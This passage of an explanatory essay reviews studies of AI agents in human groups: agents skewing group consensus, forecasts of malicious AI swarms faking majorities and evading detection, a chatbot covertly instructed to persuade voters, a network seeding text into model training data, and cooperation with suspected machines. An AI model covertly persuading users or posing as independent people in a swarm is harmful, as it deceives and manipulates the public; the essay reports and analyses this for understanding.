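|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 | – |
| 3 | 21 | 0.75 | +8% |
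| 8 | 16 | 0.53 | −23% |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 | −14.5% |
| 18 | 6 | 0.725 | +4% |

A few agents helped the group agree, while a larger minority made agreement harder. With 18 agents, agreement recovered, but the group described the figure as the agents did. It used words like "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical", whereas the group with three agents used words like "rabbit" and "sit". People in the group with 18 agents were also less happy with the final description.

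Chen and colleagues attribute this to two differences between agents and people. The agents all ran on the same model, so their opening descriptions were much more similar to each other than people's were. In the first 20 rounds, the agents also adopted less of their partners' wording than people did.

Together, these habits give agents influence out of proportion to their number. In a group with eight agents, a person meets one in about 14 of the 40 rounds and reads nearly the same description each time. The other 15 people initially offer 15 different descriptions, so the agents' version can be the most familiar one even though agents are a minority. With three agents, a person meets one in only about five rounds, too few to pull people away from their own ideas. With 18, a person meets one in about 31. Between these numbers, the agents' descriptions compete with the people's, and neither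 fully replaces the other.

The researchers also measured how far each side moved towards the other's starting point. If *d* is the distance between a description and the other side's average opening description, a member's movement is:

movement = *d* in the first round − *d* in the last round

With three agents, the agents appeared to move more than the people, but three is too few to be sure. In all the groups with more agents, the people moved significantly more than the agents.

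Further groups with eight agents support this explanation. When the researchers told the agents to stick to their own wording, agreement fell by another 10 percent, but the agents had more influence on the ideas in the final description. This resembles the voting game, where zealot bots prevented agreement. When the researchers used a weaker model that couldn't keep its descriptions consistent, agreement rose to 0.725, slightly higher than in the all-human group. The agents' effect on a group therefore depends on how they behave as well as how many there are.

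The exact percentages deserve little weight. The numbers of participants imply only one group per condition. Members of each group influenced each other for 40 rounds, so the significance tests, which assume they were independent, overstate the strength of the evidence. Another group with three agents might have agreed less than the all-human group. The drop in agreement with eight agents is better supported, because the groups with differently instructed agents also had low agreement. But all the groups described the same figure, and all the agents came from one family of models.

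A smaller experiment points the other way. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, arranged 25 participants in a grid, where each saw statements from neighbouring positions about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. Participants wrote the statement they thought the group would accept, and new participants took over for the next of eight rounds. The researchers scored each statement *z* as +1 (yes), 0 (neutral) or −1 (no), and measured polarisation as the variance of these scores:

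*P* = average of (*z* − mean of *z*)²

*P* is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the group splits evenly into yes and no. An all-human grid ended at 0.45 and a half-AI grid at 0.20. Gaubert and colleagues ran each only once and call the results preliminary. They ran an all-AI grid 21 times, and the published margin of error implies that individual runs typically differed from the average by about 0.3. The 0.25 gap between the human and mixed grids could therefore be due to chance.

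The task may also explain the difference between the two experiments. Gaubert and colleagues asked the agents to write something the group could accept, which encourages compromise. In the all-AI grids, polarisation was significantly higher at the end when the researchers asked the agents for their own opinions instead.

### Could AI accounts manufacture a consensus?

None of the agents in these groups was trying to mislead anyone. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues considered what might happen if many agents tried to. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. A swarm can also work across several platforms.

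They worry most about false consensus. A swarm could join many separate communities and write in the style of each, so that a view seems to be shared by people with nothing else in common. Users who follow what their peers appear to think would then move towards that view and repeat it, making it look even more popular.

This could also make a group worse at judging facts. Suppose 100 residents each estimate what a new school will cost, and a typical guess is $2 million too high or too low. If the guesses are independent, most of the errors cancel, and the average is typically wrong by only about $200,000. If one operator then adds 50 accounts that all guess $3 million too high, the average becomes about $1 million too high, and residents who think they are seeing 150 separate opinions will trust it more than before.

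Schroeder and colleagues call their forecasts of harm "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms and other institutions respond. The evidence is much stronger for some steps in these forecasts than for others.

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI accounts can pass for people in a real discussion | Tested on ChangeMyView for four months, though Reddit removed many of the accounts |
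| AI-written arguments change what people say they think | Well tested in surveys, and less rigorously on Reddit |
| People act differently when they learn what others do or think | Tested in cooperation games and donation experiments |
| Many AI accounts coordinate on a real platform with little supervision | No clear evidence that anyone has done this at scale |
| Users mistake a swarm for an independent majority and change their views | Not tested with a swarm on a real platform |
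| A community or electorate then makes a worse decision | Not tested |

The second step has strong support. For example, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people.

The main disagreement is about what limited earlier campaigns. The Russian accounts of 2016 had no detectable effect on voters' opinions, and Schroeder and colleagues argue that this was because human staff were too slow and expensive to adapt their messages as an AI swarm could. If so, AI could make such campaigns much more effective. But the 2016 posts also failed to reach most people, which cheaper writing would not fix, and the largest networks of 2020 got most of their audience when real users reshared their posts.

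A swarm could partly avoid this problem by commenting where an audience already exists, as the accounts on ChangeMyView and the fake commenters under Romanian TikTok videos did. This is a good reason to take the forecast seriously, but it isn't evidence that the later steps would follow.

It is also uncertain how well platforms could detect AI swarms. Platforms often find coordinated accounts because their posts or timing are suspiciously similar, and AI agents can vary both. However, the agents in the description game were much more alike than people were, because they shared a model. Platforms might be able to detect a swarm by this similarity, unless its operator used several models or instructed the agents to differ.

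Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms look for coordination instead of judging whether each post is true. This would cover deceptive networks whose posts contain nothing false, but it also risks punishing genuine campaigners, who often post similar things at the same time.

### AI in actual campaigns

In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a later article focused on Africa, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) find "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying strategy and local knowledge while AI handles translation and volume.

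At least one state-backed operation has already worked partly in this way. The article describes a study which found that the operation published more articles after it began using AI. In a survey experiment, readers found these articles no less credible than its earlier ones. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who traced the Cartier story about Zelenska, co-wrote the study. The results show that AI can increase output without an obvious loss of quality, but they don't show how many people read the extra articles or changed their minds.

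Some operations may not need human readers. Schroeder, Cha and their co-authors point to "Pravda", a pro-Kremlin network that copies articles across hundreds of websites with few visitors. They think the network is aimed mainly at the software that collects text for training language models. If so, visitor numbers would be a misleading measure of its reach, because chatbots could repeat its claims.

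### A chatbot with a hidden agenda

A company that controls a popular chatbot could influence people without creating any fake accounts. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. The participants used a specially built chatbot for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week with it, on any topic.

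The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an ordinary version. At the end, some of them also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

| Type of persuasion | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 95 percent confidence interval |
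|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 1 point | −1.6 to 3.7 |
| One open conversation | 21 points | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert effect on this question could well be zero. On a more detailed scale combining three questions, it was 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. The covert effect on that scale was only just statistically significant in a test for change in the intended direction.

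The effect was so small partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to raise the topic. After five weeks, it had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was meant to persuade. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but 40 percent still never encountered the subject. They had chosen basic income partly because it comes up easily in conversations about jobs and money, so the chatbot would probably have had even fewer chances to raise most other political issues.

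But rarity explains only part of the gap. The covert instruction raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, its average effect on them was

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

which is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard the argument over twice as often, but it did not change their views more. A passing remark may simply be a weak argument. The sentences that mentioned basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

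The open conversation also had the advantage that people answered the questions immediately afterwards. Some of those 21 points would probably have faded. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues had the chatbot present social media favourably, and the effect fell from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations within three weeks.

People targeted by covert persuasion also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. If a company made its chatbot argue harder, more users would notice. Outsiders could also expose the persuasion by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers.

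Even one point could matter in a close vote, though the true effect may be smaller and most voters know more about candidates than about basic income. The experiment is still good evidence that surveys overstate how much a chatbot can influence people who use it for other things. It is much weaker evidence about swarms, because a single chatbot can't make people think that a crowd agrees with it. A chatbot also has to wait for its users to raise a suitable subject. In the last week of September 2026, with the US midterm elections approaching, only about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude were about elections or voting, according to figures from Anthropic that Velez and colleagues cite. Fake accounts, by contrast, can join discussions where people are already arguing about an election.

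## What people do when they suspect that others are machines

The AI accounts on ChangeMyView could win arguments because other users thought they were people. Once users learn that such accounts exist, they may doubt genuine ones too. If people cooperate less with anyone who might be a machine, bots could harm cooperation even in groups without bots.

### When other members may consult AI

Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, tested this with 241 people from the University of Bonn's pool of volunteers, who played two games in groups of four. Of these, 81 could not use AI and knew that nobody else in their group could either. Another 80 could not use it but were told that some of the others might. The remaining 80 were allowed to use AI, so what the second set had been told was true. The main comparison is between the first two sets, who differed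 only in what they knew about the others.

The first game was a single round of the public goods game, with 20 tokens for each player. The second was a weakest-link game, in which the result depends on whoever gives least, much as a joint report can't go out until its slowest author has finished. Each player has 20 hours and decides how many to give to a group project. A player then earns:

20 − own hours + 1.6 × (the fewest hours that any member gave)

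If everyone gives 20 hours, each earns 32 coins, compared with 20 if nobody gives any. If three give 20 and the fourth gives 5, the three earn 8 each and the fourth earns 23, less than the 32 they would have earned by giving 20. So players have no reason to free ride, but they do have reason to fear that someone else will give less than they do.

| Average per player | Nobody could use AI | Others might use AI |
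|---|---|---|
| Tokens given | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Tokens expected from others | 7.8 | 7.3 (not significant) |
| Tokens that others were thought to consider appropriate | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Hours given | 12.6 | 10.4 |
| Hours expected from others | 11.4 | 9.4 |

Contributions were 22 percent lower and effort was 18 percent lower when others might use AI. The paper reports these gaps as 29 and 21 percent because it calculates them as a share of the lower value in each comparison.

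Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted that effort would rise, because AI could help people see that everyone gains when all give 20 hours. But in this game, a little doubt about each member can be enough to make giving nothing the better choice. Suppose a player thinks that each of the other three will give either 20 hours or none. Giving 20 earns her 32 coins if all three give and nothing otherwise, while giving none guarantees her 20. She should give only if the chance that all three will give is above 62.5 percent. That chance is 73 percent if she thinks each is 90 percent likely to give, but only 51 percent if she thinks each is 80 percent likely, in which case she should keep her hours.

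Such doubts were reasonable, because chatbots gave conflicting advice and players could not know which one, if any, their partners would ask. When the researchers asked two chatbots how to play the game, 100 times each, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving no hours 81 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving all 20 hours 95 times.

Conditional cooperation explains the result of the public goods game less well. Players gave about two tokens less, although they expected the others to give only half a token less. Their estimate of how much the others thought one *should* give was two tokens lower. Players also felt less close to members who might use AI, rating their closeness at 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 11, compared with 6.2 in the groups without AI. They may therefore have felt less obliged to be generous. However, the researchers asked about these beliefs after the players had chosen,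 so some players may have given answers that justified their choices.

The evidence for both declines is fairly weak. The paper relies partly on one-sided tests, which can detect a change in only one direction. A standard two-sided comparison of the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.07 for contributions and 0.05 for effort, so either difference could be due to chance.

### When an AI may decide for a partner

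Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, ran a much larger experiment and found no harm from the mere possibility that AI was making a player's decisions. They had 2,905 people play five two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, one player can send the other money, which the experimenter triples, and hope to get some back. In the stag hunt, cooperating earns the most if both players do it and the least for a player who does it alone. In the other two games, the players divided a sum of money and tried to pick the same planet from a list. ChatGPT sometimes made the decisions for one player, a real person who kept whatever it earned.

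Some participants made two choices in each game, one in case their partner decided and one in case ChatGPT did. They were less cooperative towards ChatGPT in all five games. For example:

| Share of people who | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Sent money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |

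Other participants knew only that their partner could have left the decision to ChatGPT, and they had to make a single choice without finding out whether that had happened. On an index that combined all the games, they were as cooperative as people who knew that a human was deciding, and the sample was large enough to rule out a drop as large as the one caused by a known AI. They cooperated this much even though they expected others to use ChatGPT, and players did hand it 41 percent of these decisions. Dvorak and colleagues conclude that people who are in doubt behave as if they were dealing with a human.

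Less cooperation did not always mean lower earnings, because ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earned 5 points each, and two defectors earned 3 each. If only one player defected, that player earned 8 and the other earned 1. At the rates in the table, two people playing each other would average about 4.4 points. Someone playing against ChatGPT would earn about 6.5 and the person it represented about 3.0. Their average of 4.7 would be higher than that of two people playing each other, but the person who had relied on ChatGPT would bear the loss from the other player's reluctance to cooperate with it.

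### One machine among people

Many online groups contain a few bots among a majority of people. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, studied this mix with 236 people, in groups of three people and one bot. Each group played ten rounds of a public goods game, and each player had 100 tokens per round. The researchers told some groups that the bot was human and others that it was an AI. The bot gave everything, gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. After each round, players saw the group's total but not who had given what.

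The label made almost no difference. The estimated gap was 0.4 tokens, and the margin of error excludes gaps above about 4. The bot's strategy had no significant effect either, probably because players saw its contribution only as part of a total that included two other people's. Players gave more after rounds in which the rest of the group had given more.

This analysis could have missed an early effect. It predicts each contribution from the previous round, so it leaves out round one, when players had only the label to guide them. If the label lowered contributions in one round and they stayed lower, the model would also attribute part of the later reduction to that round rather than to the label.

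In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) had nearly 2,000 people play 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Every player was human, but the researchers told some of them that the other three were machines. These players gave between 2.4 and 4.0 fewer tokens per round than players who knew that their partners were human. Since all the partners were in fact human, the gap must come from what players believed. Players who were told that only one or two of their partners were machines gave no less than those who believed that all their partners were human.

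### Why the experiments disagree

The number of partners whom players believed to be machines could explain why Mutzner and colleagues found no effect and Makovi and colleagues did. Someone who thinks that two of her three partners are human still has people to be fair to. Mutzner and colleagues also point out that players who saw only totals could not single out the AI. That can't be the whole explanation, because Makovi and colleagues also found their gap in groups that saw only totals.

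The Bonn result conflicts more directly with the finding of Dvorak and colleagues, because players in both experiments knew only that AI might be involved. But the experiments differed in fairness. The Bonn players had to do without a tool that others might be using, and may have resented it, while everyone in the larger experiment played both with and without AI support. The Bonn players might have reacted the same way if the others had been allowed a calculator instead of AI.

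Group size could also matter, since three partners who may be using AI give a player more to worry about than one. The Bonn players also made each decision only once, whereas Mutzner and colleagues' groups had ten rounds to learn that their partners behaved normally. The Bonn result could also be a fluke. Together, these experiments suggest that people cooperate less when they are confident that their partners are machines, and that the mere possibility usually has a much smaller effect.

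How people treat machines also depends on the kind of cooperation. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies in which human and machine partners performed equally well. In nine studies of helping or sharing, people were much less generous to machines than to humans, by 0.65 standard deviations. In 13 studies of strategic choices in economic games, the gap was only 0.09 and not statistically significant. In 18 studies of whether people took risks by relying on a partner, it was close to zero. People may be less generous to a machine but still work with it when that benefits them. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of the wider research, similarly concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation.

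Online communities depend heavily on kindness, such as when someone writes a long answer to a stranger's question. If suspecting that others are machines makes people less kind than the strategic games suggest, that suspicion could do more harm on a forum than in a market.

### Rewards, punishments and conversation

Makovi and colleagues also tested whether players would cooperate more with supposed machines if they could reward or punish each other at a cost to themselves. Either option alone raised contributions, but players who believed their partners were machines still gave less than the others. When both options were available, the gap disappeared.

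The likely reason is that people tried to exploit supposed machines. When only rewards were available, players who received two or three rewards from "machines" tended to give less in the next round, as if to see whether they could earn the same rewards by giving less. They stopped doing this when punishment was also possible, even though players rarely punished anyone. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the experiment, so it needs a separate test. Part of the gap may also have closed because players gave less to known humans. When players could both reward and punish, rather than do only one, contributions to supposed machines rose by 1.8 tokens and contributions to known humans fell by 1.0, though that fall was not significant.

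Makovi and colleagues would probably choose rewards alone for a social network where people can't tell who is human. Punishment causes resentment among people, and adding it to rewards did not make people cooperate more with one another.

Conversation may be even better at getting people to cooperate with machines. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against the language model GPT-5.2. Those who played against the model cooperated 49 percent of the time without communication and 84 percent of the time when they could chat with it before each game. With chat, people cooperated with the AI at least as much as with a human. They also tended to keep cooperating with the AI whatever it did, whereas they usually matched a human's choices.

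This trust was justified, because the AI rarely defected first. But a dishonest operator could also have an AI account chat with people to gain their trust before taking advantage of them. Conversation reduces the harm suspicion does to cooperation, but it doesn't help people work out whom to suspect.

### Do warnings make people doubt what is true?

In these experiments, the researchers told players who was supposedly a machine. Social media users have to guess, and Makovi and colleagues note that people are not very good at it. Users may therefore treat a person they mistake for a bot as they would treat a bot. In Makovi and colleagues' experiment, every "machine" was in fact a person, who received less than they would have if the other players had known they were human.

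A public warning about bots could increase such mistakes, but the closest evidence comes from warnings about false claims rather than fake accounts. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Hoes, Aitken and colleagues showed realistic social media posts to 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Some saw fact-checks, some saw tips for spotting false news, some saw news coverage of misinformation, and a control group saw none of these. Everyone then judged the accuracy of several true and false claims.

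In the United States and Poland, most of these measures made people less likely to believe the true claims as well as the false ones. The effects in Hong Kong were in the same direction but were not statistically significant. *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* (2023) also reports that warnings about misinformation can make news in general seem less credible.

Other results are more reassuring. Most of the measures that Hoes and colleagues tested did not change people's trust in institutions such as the media, and in the United States all the effects had disappeared a week later. *Striking the balance between fake and real* found no overall effect of warnings on how well people told true claims from false ones. However, the warnings lowered belief in accurate information under some conditions, and their effects depended on how much people already trusted the media.

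Labels on individual posts have a clearer benefit. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2024) tested them with 2,049 people. The labels reduced trust in false information whether they came from the platform, fact-checkers, other users or an AI. *Fact checks work* (Reynolds, 2024) describes research in which labels made people less likely to believe and share false claims, even if they distrusted fact-checkers. These results don't show whether labels also make people doubt posts without one.

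### The dilemma of warning the public

A general warning can do more harm than good even if it makes people doubt false claims more than true ones, because true claims are usually far more common. Let *f* be the share of claims that are false, *D* the fall in belief in each false claim, and *d* the fall in belief in each true one. The warning prevents more mistakes than it causes only if

*f* × *D* > (1 − *f*) × *d*

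If 5 percent of claims are false, a warning prevents more errors than it causes only if it lowers belief in false claims (*D*) by more than 19 times as much as it lowers belief in true ones (*d*). Suppose someone reads 100 such claims, and a warning lowers belief in the false ones by 10 percentage points and in the true ones by 2. On average, the reader will believe 0.5 fewer false claims and 1.9 fewer true ones. The same calculation applies to accounts, because people who wrongly suspect a genuine person may not answer or ally with them.

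This counts all mistakes as equally bad, but they often aren't. A person who believes in a fake cancer cure may die as a result, while doubting a true story about a football transfer does no harm. If believing a false claim is ten times as harmful as doubting a true one, the warning in the example is well worth giving. General warnings therefore make most sense when a deception is dangerous or unusually common, such as when a network of fake accounts is active in the last week of a campaign.

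Naming particular posts or accounts avoids much of this problem, but someone has to check them first, and new fakes get through in the meantime. Wrongly naming a genuine person is also worse than giving a vague warning. Identifying every AI can also reduce cooperation. Dvorak and colleagues found that cooperation fell only when people knew that ChatGPT had made the decision. Players used ChatGPT for 38 percent of decisions when their partner would know, compared with 41 percent otherwise. Less cooperation is desirable if the AI belongs to a deceptive network, but harmful if it was a reliable partner.

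Suspicion also helps people discredit genuine opponents, because anyone can call a crowd fake. Real people can seldom prove to strangers that they are real. In Romania, even a court ruling didn't settle how much of a candidate's support was genuine.

Hoes and colleagues tried news coverage that explained how rare misinformation is, but it lowered belief in true claims about as much as ordinary coverage did. In the United States, the distrust had disappeared after a week, but so had the protection. Making the protection last would require repeating the warning, which would probably renew the distrust each time.
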